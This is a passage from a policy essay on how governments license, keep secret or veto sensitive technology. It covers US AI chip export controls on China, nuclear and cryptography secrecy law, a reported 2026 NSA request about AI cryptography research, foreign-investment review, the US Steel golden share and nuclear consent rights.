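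Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said held back American innovation, and would not enforce it in the meantime. But the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. This created confusion because the rule had also moved older requirements to new places in the regulations. One of these, from 2023, required a licence to supply companies with Chinese parent companies anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that exporters had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether it still applied. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, a year after the announcement, BIS (2026) confirmed that it did. The uncertainty during that year could have allowed a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia to buy chips, and could have led a cautious exporter to lose lawful sales elsewhere.

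### Selling to China for a share of the money

The government also began taking a share of the sales it allowed. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits. That August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China in return for licences. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share.

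Both deals raised a legal problem because ECRA forbids fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The H200 deal seems designed to avoid this problem. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips, which are made abroad for Nvidia, passed through the United States so that the government could collect the money as an import tariff.

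The licensing side came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January on the day of publication. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. One is on memory speed, at 6,500 gigabytes per second. The other is on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

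TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which is below the limit of 21,000. Its memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes per second, which is also within the limit for memory bandwidth.

The exporter must also have an independent American laboratory test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers, and no American order may be delayed. The last two conditions protect American buyers from a shortage and keep China's supply smaller than America's. They have little to do with how China might use the chips.

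Case-by-case review gives officials considerable discretion, and the politics had already changed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and a 25% charge on that would come to about $600 million. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, as saying in November that the company was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

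### The chip rules in force in December 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import chips could often rent them in another country. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricts this from 19 November. BIS regards cloud computing as a service, so the rule covers the export and transfer of chips rather than their rental. Anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

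"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so a customer would reach the threshold long before it could train one. The threshold will also cover plenty of ordinary business computing, though BIS has exempted one large, harmless category, the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading its work over several connected sites.

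| Who gets the chips | Is a licence needed? | How BIS decides |
|---|---|---|
| Users in China, chips up to about the H200's level | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| Users in China, more powerful chips | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Companies with a Chinese parent, in other countries | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Data centres anywhere that supply Chinese companies above the threshold | Yes, except for commercial recommendation systems | Case by case |
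| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, except for American-owned companies that meet reporting rules | BIS added them because of the risk of smuggling |
| Close allies such as Britain and Japan | Usually not | The checks on end users and end uses still apply |

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the classification for model weights. So the United States now has detailed controls on the chips used to train models, but no longer lists trained models as controlled items.

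Enforcement will depend on what data centre operators know about their customers. A Chinese company can rent through a local firm with a different name, so the rule requires checks on indirect ownership. Renting was an obvious way round chip controls, though whether those controls have slowed Chinese AI is disputed.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Answering a foreigner's prompt would therefore not count as an export under the draft, whereas American law leaves that question open.

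The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. These provisions matter because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect. A government that wanted to slow the release of open models could presumably use the same procedure.

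### Restricted data

Scientists started nuclear secrecy themselves. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts how physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers in 1940 to keep them from Nazi Germany. One of these papers reported measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. This is one of the few cases in which keeping a result secret may have delayed a weapon programme, although the Germans had other difficulties too.

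The Atomic Energy Act turned this voluntary practice into law. It created a category called "restricted data", which covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call all such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it.

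Restricted data stays secret unless the government acts to release it, just as an activity that needs a licence stays forbidden until the government grants one, whereas most other information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The law also covers private work. In 2001 the Energy Department declared parts of a laser enrichment process to be restricted data, although a private Australian company, Silex, had developed it.

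Prosecutors rarely use these powers. A trial may require the government to confirm or reveal the secret. Even when a leak involves nuclear weapons, prosecutors tend to charge espionage instead. Mark and Scher see the Atomic Energy Act as a ready precedent for classifying AI research, and note that there are no widely reported cases of a non-state group having a nuclear weapon. That is weak evidence that secrecy works, since such a group would also need uranium or plutonium, which states have guarded closely.

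### Secrecy orders on patents

A patent normally makes an invention public in exchange for a temporary monopoly. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence and other agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation if they obey the order, but they have to prove their losses.

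At the end of fiscal year 2022, just over 6,000 secrecy orders were in force, up from about 5,000 in the mid-2000s. The government issues roughly 100 new ones a year, out of about 600,000 patent applications. Many orders cover work that the government paid for, so the total overstates the burden on purely private inventors. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the orders are justified, because they cannot read the inventions.

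In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, obtained secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Davida and the Seattle group both went to the press, causing a public row, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

### Cryptography from 1981 to 2000

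After that defeat the NSA tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and NSA representatives recommended that researchers send the agency their cryptography papers before publishing them. The NSA could ask an author to change a paper or not publish it, and the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

A voluntary system works only if everyone who has the paper cooperates. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox agreed, but copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

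The government had more power over exports. It classed strong encryption as a munition, so sending it abroad required a State Department licence. In the 1990s companies could easily get permission only for software with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French student with access to about 120 computers broke a message protected by Netscape's export version in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so the 56-bit keys that the government began to allow in 1996 had 65,536 times as many possibilities. In 1998 campaigners built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

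Export law treated a program printed on paper differently from the same program on disk. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, spent three years under criminal investigation after copies spread abroad. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export licensing rules in court. He wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. In 1996 a district court held that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on that speech. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for appeals and did not require officials to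 defend a refusal in court. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Mark and Scher point out that the decision is therefore not binding.

In January 2000 the US government let companies export most encryption products, whatever their strength, after a single technical review, and let programmers post open source encryption code after notifying officials. It did so partly because of the lawsuit, but also because foreign companies were selling strong encryption, American companies were losing business, and online shopping needed strong encryption.

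The US export limits on encryption from the 1990s were still causing harm 15 years after their repeal. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weak export-grade encryption of that period, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using it. This exposed Americans as well as the foreigners whose encryption the limits were meant to keep weak.

### The NSA's reported request of 2026

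AI revived an old problem for the NSA, that outsiders can find and publish weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic still published such results openly. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

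VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

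The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). Barrett wrote on 8 December that the NSA was disputing such reports (*NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). The evidence for a request therefore comes from press accounts, and its exact terms are uncertain.

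*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a story whose public part took less than a week. On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards. Outside cryptographers called the attack impractical. On 2 December the NSA, citing private disclosures from AI companies, urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematics that should withstand quantum computers. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but cryptocurrency prices still fell sharply.

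Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, and were speeding up their own move to the post-quantum standards, now planned for the first half of 2027.

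The companies defended the research, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Pausing the research would not stop a capable adversary, but publishing the method would help many less capable ones. The companies withheld the details, but did not say in the statement whether they had paused any of the work.

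In 1981 the NSA dealt with hundreds of academics who could publish whatever they liked, whereas in 2026 two or three companies held the most advanced results and had their own reasons to stay on good terms with the government. This makes secrecy easier to arrange and harder for outsiders to check. An informal request involves no published standard and no written decision, so a company or researcher has nothing to appeal against.

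### What the Constitution allows

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Courts and lawyers have often used his words as the test for such bans.

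The government has met that test in one notable case. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article was still restricted data, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it. The judge reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

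The ban lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. The magazine then published the article. No higher court ruled on whether information can be born secret, so the main precedent for classifying private research is one trial judge's order.

Mark and Scher apply this law to two proposals for AI. One is to classify dangerous AI research, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. They conclude that enforcing this would be a prior restraint like the one in the *Progressive* case, and that the government would need hard evidence of the danger. A judge in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but a paper on a more efficient way to train models may contribute to a disaster only years later, or never, so the damage is hard to call direct or immediate.

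They are more optimistic about the other proposal, which is to require a licence before a company releases a model. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, which they compare to object code because both are machine instructions that people do not read or discuss. Training algorithms are more like Bernstein's source code and probably are protected. However, they slightly overstate the *Bernstein* appeal ruling when they say that the court denied protection to object code, because the panel expressly left that question open.

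Even if a court treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing requirement could survive with the right procedure, which the Supreme Court set out in cases about film censors and parade permits. The law must set clear standards, officials must decide promptly, a court must be able to review the decision, and the government must justify a refusal. The legal test would also depend on whether the rule targets content. A rule about what a model may tell people, such as how to make a biological weapon, would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, while a rule that doesn't depend on content would face an easier test. Mark and Scher expect national security to count as compelling, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

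Export licensing, which the government turned to in 2026, meets these requirements poorly. ECRA still shields most decisions from ordinary court review, and the government can send an is-informed letter without a published standard for doing so. The *Bernstein* panel found much the same faults in 1999. If releasing a model counts as speech, a new licensing law with deadlines and appeals would be easier to defend in court than the old export rules.

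The encryption findings of late 2026 would make a harder case than an ordinary AI paper, because a working method of attack is closer to Morland's article than to general research. But a judge asked to block publication would also read the official statements that there was no immediate threat. The government has not had to argue this in court because the companies chose not to publish. Officials may lawfully ask companies not to publish, but threatening them might be unlawful, since the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them.

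## Government vetoes over companies

A government can also leave companies free to act but keep the power to stop a particular sale, plant closure or satellite photograph. This veto spares most companies from applying for permission. Its design determines how much power officials have.

### The parts of a veto

The trigger is the event that lets the government step in, such as a foreign company's offer for an American chip designer. A deadline limits how long officials can take. The legal standard is what they must find before they object, which may be a specific danger or something as broad as a threat to national security. Some laws require officials to give reasons, and some let the company appeal to a court. The law also has to settle whether officials can undo an activity years later if the government stayed silent when it went ahead.

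A weakness in one part of the veto process can undermine another. A company can make little use of a right of appeal if it doesn't know the government's reasons, and a deadline does little to prevent delay if officials can pause it.

### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government agencies, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. It can clear a deal, negotiate or impose conditions, or send the deal to the President, who alone can prohibit it. Filing is voluntary for most deals. Companies file anyway because clearance gives them a "safe harbor", meaning that the government will not reopen the deal unless, for example, they misled it or broke the conditions. If they don't file, CFIUS can call in the deal with no time limit, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS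 Annual Report* (2026).

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers similar powers over buyers of any nationality. In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, the Act works as a licensing system, because a buyer must notify the government and wait for approval. Buyers in other sectors don't need prior approval, but ministers can still veto a deal.

| | CFIUS | UK Act |
|---|---|---|
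| Trigger | A foreign takeover, or certain smaller investments and land purchases | Anyone gaining control of, or a large stake in, a business or asset |
| Deadline | 45 days for a review, 45 for an investigation, 15 more in extraordinary circumstances, then 15 for the President | 30 working days to decide whether to call a deal in, then 30 more, which ministers can extend by 45 |
| Legal standard | The deal threatens to impair national security | The deal poses a risk to national security, and the remedy is necessary and proportionate |
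| Reasons | The President must announce a decision, and the parties can see the unclassified evidence | Ministers must publish a notice of any final order, with a summary of their reasons |
| Appeal | Courts cannot review the President's findings but can hear constitutional claims | Courts can review whether ministers acted lawfully |
| If the government stays silent | The deal can go ahead, but CFIUS can call it in at any time | In the 17 sectors the deal has no legal effect; elsewhere ministers usually have up to five years to call it in |

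In the United States, companies' right to see the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. President Obama ordered it to sell them in 2012. Two years later, a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. But by law, courts still cannot review the President's finding of a threat. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, concludes that most challenges to the government's use of these powers would probably fail.

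### How often the government objects

Most deals pass without conditions. In 2025, CFIUS handled 207 full notices and 140 short declarations. It cleared two-thirds of all these filings in the first stage. It cleared 15 of the notices after the parties agreed to conditions. The parties abandoned seven deals because they rejected CFIUS's conditions or because CFIUS found none that would work, and the President prohibited two. Conditions are therefore the most common outcome once CFIUS finds a risk that other laws do not deal with.

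Negotiation suits both sides because the company keeps its deal and the government gains some control over a business that it might otherwise know little about. Typical conditions require the company to keep data in the United States, limit who may see sensitive technology, or appoint a security officer approved by the government. The government must check that the company complies, often for years. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of conditions, and its agencies had made 40 site visits during the year. A prohibition is easier to enforce, but the country loses the benefits of the investment.

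CFIUS reviews can last longer than their deadlines suggest. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices and refiled 51 of those 61, which restarts the review period. Most withdrew after CFIUS had told them of a risk, to gain time to consider its terms. The company requests the withdrawal, but CFIUS may otherwise refer the case to the President. Government shutdowns also suspended the deadlines for a total of more than 120 days in late 2025 and early 2026.

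The British figures look similar. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) counts 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026. Officials reviewed 1,220 notified deals and called in 54 of them, along with six that nobody had notified. They issued nine final orders, eight setting conditions and one blocking the deal. According to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026), they cleared 44 called-in deals without further action, and the parties withdrew from four.

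Only five of the nine orders came from notified deals, about one for every 240 that officials reviewed. The other buyers all had to wait too. Officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a compulsory notification, and the 30-day review period starts only then. When a deal ended in a final order, the median time from notification was 122 working days, or nearly six months. Only 99 of those days counted towards the official limit, because the count stops whenever officials demand information. Outsiders can't judge from the published notices how much harm the five orders prevented, so they can't tell whether the orders were worth the delay to everyone else.

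The UK government plans to make buyers notify it of fewer types of AI deal and more types of data centre deal, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). This would shift some of the focus from software to the physical sites that run it, where a change of ownership is easier to see.

### The golden share in US Steel

A golden share gives its holder the right to block certain company decisions, even if it owns few or no ordinary shares. European governments used golden shares to keep some control over businesses they privatised. Britain still has them in defence companies such as Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, according to Fortune (2025), although it had to give up the one in its main airport company in 2003. China has used a similar device, the special management share, in technology companies since the early 2010s.

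The United States obtained its first golden share in June 2025. Japan's Nippon Steel had agreed to buy US Steel in December 2023. CFIUS found a security risk but could not agree on a remedy, and President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. President Trump, who had also opposed the deal, ordered a new review and then approved it in return for a security agreement and the golden share.

The security agreement is secret, but the company's charter is public. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the clause, under which US Steel needs the government's written consent to:

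- change its charter, apart from changes that the security agreement provides for;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or move its legal home abroad;
- reduce, waive or delay the investments that it promised;
- close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 2027, or any other production site before June 2035, except for temporary stoppages and emergencies;
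- depart from the government's recommendations on trade cases;
- make a significant purchase of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers;
- let its average price over six months fall below 85% of a market index;
- accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions;
- cut employees' base pay before June 2030;
- make major changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel, unless they benefit the company or its customers.

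While Donald Trump is President, the consent must come from him or someone he chooses. At any other time it must come from the Treasury and Commerce Departments. The White House told Spotlight PA (2025) that the share belongs to whoever is President, but the charter names Trump. In November 2025, Trump gave his consent rights to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the company's board (Trump, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025).

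The clause works as a licensing requirement for ten kinds of decision, although it is called a veto. None of these decisions has legal force without the government's written consent, so the government can block one by not replying. The clause sets no deadline for a reply, and the government does not have to give reasons or refuse only on security grounds.

The government used the power within months. In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would close the Granite City steelworks, which employed about 800 people. The administration refused to allow the closure, and the company dropped the plan.

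The *Harvard Law Review* article defends the share as more flexible than fixed conditions, because the company can try to persuade the government that a particular closure makes sense. It also argues that companies consent to such terms. The first point is good, but the second is weaker because Nippon Steel consented only after one President had blocked its deal, and no court could have reviewed the finding that it was a threat. Trade expert Scott Lincicome, quoted in Techdirt, wrote that the American military needs very little domestic steel and gets none from US Steel. Even if a long war would change that, a minimum price for steel has little to do with security.

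### State stakes in AI companies

China already has a share of this kind in a company that develops AI. Since 2021 a state-backed investor has held 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent, with the right to appoint a director. In August 2025 the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, in return for grants it had mostly already promised.

Proposals for government stakes in American AI developers followed in 2026. In June, the President named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible targets (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). Senator Bernie Sanders was also interested, according to *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (PYMNTS, 2026). His bill would claim half of every "systemically important" AI company, from developers to chip makers, and pay Americans an annual dividend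 (Wu, 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that each leading company give the government 5%, according to a Financial Times report described in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). There seems to be no public report of the government taking a stake in an AI developer.

These stakes would differ from the US Steel golden share, which lets the government block decisions but brings in no money. A government with a 5% stake would receive 5% of any dividends but would usually be outvoted. It would need special rights or a majority stake to block the release of a dangerous model, and as majority owner it would lose money by doing so. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation.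 If so, a large stake without special rights could leave the government with less control than it has now.

### Satellite images

American companies need a Commerce Department licence to run an imaging satellite, and the licence can give the government a veto. In 1994 President Clinton allowed companies to sell much sharper pictures than before, on the condition that the government could restrict what they photographed or sold when national security, foreign policy or international obligations required it. People in the industry call this "shutter control". A company can photograph freely until it receives an order. Since 2000, government policy has been to limit each order to the smallest area and shortest time necessary, but orders have no fixed deadline.

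When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, it bought exclusive rights to commercial satellite images of the country instead of forbidding them. The Pentagon's mapping agency paid about $1.9 million a month for the images from Ikonos, then the only commercial satellite with images sharp enough to show objects a metre across. The arrangement lasted about two months.

Buying the images had several advantages for the government. News organisations would probably have challenged an order in court as a prior restraint, but they had little ground to challenge a purchase. The military also got pictures it could use and share, and the company got paid. Reporters and aid agencies lost access just as they would have under an order, but the public could see that the deal existed, what it cost and when it ended.

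A purchase like this works only when there are very few sellers. Many companies, including Chinese and European ones, now sell detailed images, so since 2020 the Commerce Department has sorted satellites into tiers according to whether customers can get similar images elsewhere. A satellite's licence does not include shutter control if foreign companies already sell images that are as good. Officials concluded, reasonably, that restricting an American seller achieves little when buyers can go to a foreign one.

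During the Iran war of 2026, press reports described satellite companies withholding images of the region at the American government's request. The government can make such a request without a legal finding or a budget, and, as with the NSA's reported request on cryptography, there is no order for anyone to challenge. Companies find it hard to refuse because the government is one of the industry's biggest customers and issues its licences. In 2001 taxpayers paid for the restriction. When a company withholds images without compensation, it loses sales, its other customers lose access to the images, and journalists find it harder to check what either side says about a strike.

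### Bargaining under the threat of a veto

A government can use a veto as a bargaining tool when it can attach conditions to approval and the company would lose more from refusal than officials would. Suppose a takeover is worth $100 million to the buyer. The buyer should accept any conditions that cost it less than that, even ones unrelated to the risk. A narrow legal standard and a court willing to enforce it keep demands close to the risk, but CFIUS works under a broad standard and courts do little to enforce it.

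Nippon Steel's promises show how much more a company may offer when it needs a government's approval. In 2024 it offered to invest $2.7 billion in US Steel's plants, and by June 2025 it had committed to about $11 billion. It may have planned to spend some of that anyway, but most of the increase came after Biden blocked the deal, when the company needed a President to reverse the decision. The charge on chip sales to China arose in a similar way, because Nvidia needed a licence and the government wanted money.

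The power also changes behaviour when nobody uses it. Presidents made decisions on only nine of the 2,263 notices that companies filed from 2016 to 2025, or 0.4%. Yet companies paid lawyers, and in recent years filing fees of up to $300,000, to submit notices that were mostly voluntary, which suggests that they took the veto seriously. Other buyers presumably never made an offer, or chose a smaller stake to avoid review. These deals don't appear in annual reports, so a low number of prohibitions may mean either that the veto rarely matters or that it is a strong deterrent.

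The veto probably deters some buyers much less than others. CFIUS identified thousands of potential deals in 2025 that nobody had filed. It investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. A buyer with something to hide might reasonably decide not to file, although the government could then force it to sell the business at any time.

Companies allow for this uncertainty in their contracts. Nippon Steel agreed to pay US Steel $565 million, nearly 4% of the purchase price, if regulators blocked the deal. Katten (2026) advises buyers in sensitive British sectors to estimate what government conditions would cost them and to protect themselves through a lower price, an indemnity from the seller or an earnout, which is part of the price paid only if the business later meets its targets.

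Investors can estimate the risk from the share price of the company on sale. If they ignore the cost of waiting, the price implies this chance that the deal will close:

chance = (share price − price if the deal fails) ÷ (offer − price if the deal fails)

Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for U.S. Steel, 40% above the market price of about $39. If the shares had then traded at $47, and investors had expected them to fall back to $39 if the deal failed, the price would have implied a (47 − 39) ÷ (55 − 39), or 50%, chance of the deal going through. But when Biden blocked the deal, the shares closed at about $30. With $30 as the fallback, the same $47 implies a 68% chance. The market price is therefore only a rough measure of how likely investors think a veto is, and it also reflects every other reason a deal might fail.

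## Vetoes over how other states use nuclear technology

A government that sells a reactor abroad no longer has physical control of it. Supplier states usually keep some influence by insisting on consent rights, which let them approve or refuse what the buyer later does with the fuel, the equipment and anything made with them. The United States has the most detailed rules of this kind, and in 2026 it agreed terms with Saudi Arabia that divided Congress.

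### Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act

American companies cannot export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel until the United States has a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets the terms. Congress tightened them in 1978, four years after India tested a nuclear device. As Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, an agreement with a state outside the five recognised nuclear powers must meet nine conditions:

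1. Safeguards stay on the transferred material and equipment permanently.
2. The partner accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, whoever supplied it.
3. The partner uses nothing it receives for a nuclear explosive or any other military purpose.
4. The United States can demand the return of what it supplied, and of any special nuclear material made with it, if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.
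5. The partner passes no material or restricted data to anyone else without American consent.
6. The partner guards the material properly.
7. The partner gets approval before it enriches or reprocesses the material.
8. The partner gets approval for where it stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
9. The same conditions apply to anything the partner makes with sensitive nuclear technology from the United States.

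Conditions 5, 7 and 8 contain the consent rights, which people often call vetoes. These rights work more like licences, because the partner cannot reprocess its fuel if the US government never replies.

The right to demand the return of nuclear material and equipment is probably the hardest to use. A government that has just tested a bomb is unlikely to hand back its plutonium, and a reactor that has run for years is too radioactive to ship. Cutting off supplies is more practical. US law requires the government to stop nuclear exports to any state, other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, that tests a device or seriously violates its safeguards, although the President can waive this.

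Congress has 90 days to review an agreement, 30 for consultation with its foreign affairs committees and 60 for both houses to act. Only days of "continuous session" count, which excludes long adjournments. An ordinary agreement can then take effect unless Congress has enacted a resolution of disapproval. This gives Congress a veto, but a weak one, because the President can veto the resolution. Presidents usually support their own agreements, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses to block an agreement.

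Congress used to have more power, because the 1978 law let its two houses block an agreement without the President's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not overrule the executive in this way, and Congress rewrote the procedure two years later.

The President can also exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions after judging that insisting on it would seriously damage non-proliferation or national security. An exempted agreement fails unless Congress votes for it within the 60 days. A president who wants an agreement to pass easily therefore has good reason to meet the nine conditions and drop any terms stricter than the law requires.

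### How consent follows the material

US consent rights cover material produced using US exports, including the plutonium that forms in reactor fuel. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year. The fresh fuel contains no plutonium, but the spent fuel is about 1% plutonium, or 200 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so a year's spent fuel contains enough for about 25.

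Those rights depend on where the fuel and the reactor came from:

| Reactor | Fuel | Plutonium that needs American consent |
|---|---|---|
| French | 20 tonnes American | 200 kg |
| American | 20 tonnes Russian | 200 kg |
| French | 5 tonnes American, 15 tonnes Russian | 50 kg |
| Russian | 20 tonnes Russian | None |

In the third case, inspectors cannot tell which plutonium came from American fuel, so governments usually divide the plutonium in proportion to the fuel. They keep accounts of how much each country has rights over, much as a bank records deposits without tracking individual notes. More than one country can hold rights over the same material. If Australian uranium is enriched in the United States and used in a Japanese reactor, Japan needs consent from both Australia and the United States to reprocess the spent fuel.

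The last row shows the main weakness. A country that buys everything from Russia, or mines its own uranium and builds its own centrifuges, needs no American permission. IAEA inspectors can still check whether it is diverting material, but they cannot forbid it to enrich uranium, which the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows its members to do under safeguards. The United States has therefore tried to use its agreements to obtain promises about a partner's whole programme, including the parts that do not depend on American supplies.

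### Case-by-case consent, advance consent and a promise to abstain

Japan at first sought American approvals one at a time. In August 1978 it asked to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, the first such request under that year's law, and it made similar requests for the next ten years. For each approval of this kind, the Energy Secretary must publish a finding that it will not harm American security, report to Congress and wait 15 days. Separate approvals let the United States change its decisions as circumstances change, but power companies have to plan for decades, and a reprocessing contract is of little use to them if the United States might refuse the next shipment.

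In 1988 the United States and Japan replaced case-by-case approval with advance consent. Japan could ship spent fuel to Europe for 30 years without asking again, and a related approval let it bring the separated plutonium home by sea. Japan now owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, much of it still in Europe, which is enough for about 5,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Japan has shown no sign of wanting to build any, but by signing the 1988 agreement the United States gave up most of its chance to slow the stockpile's growth.

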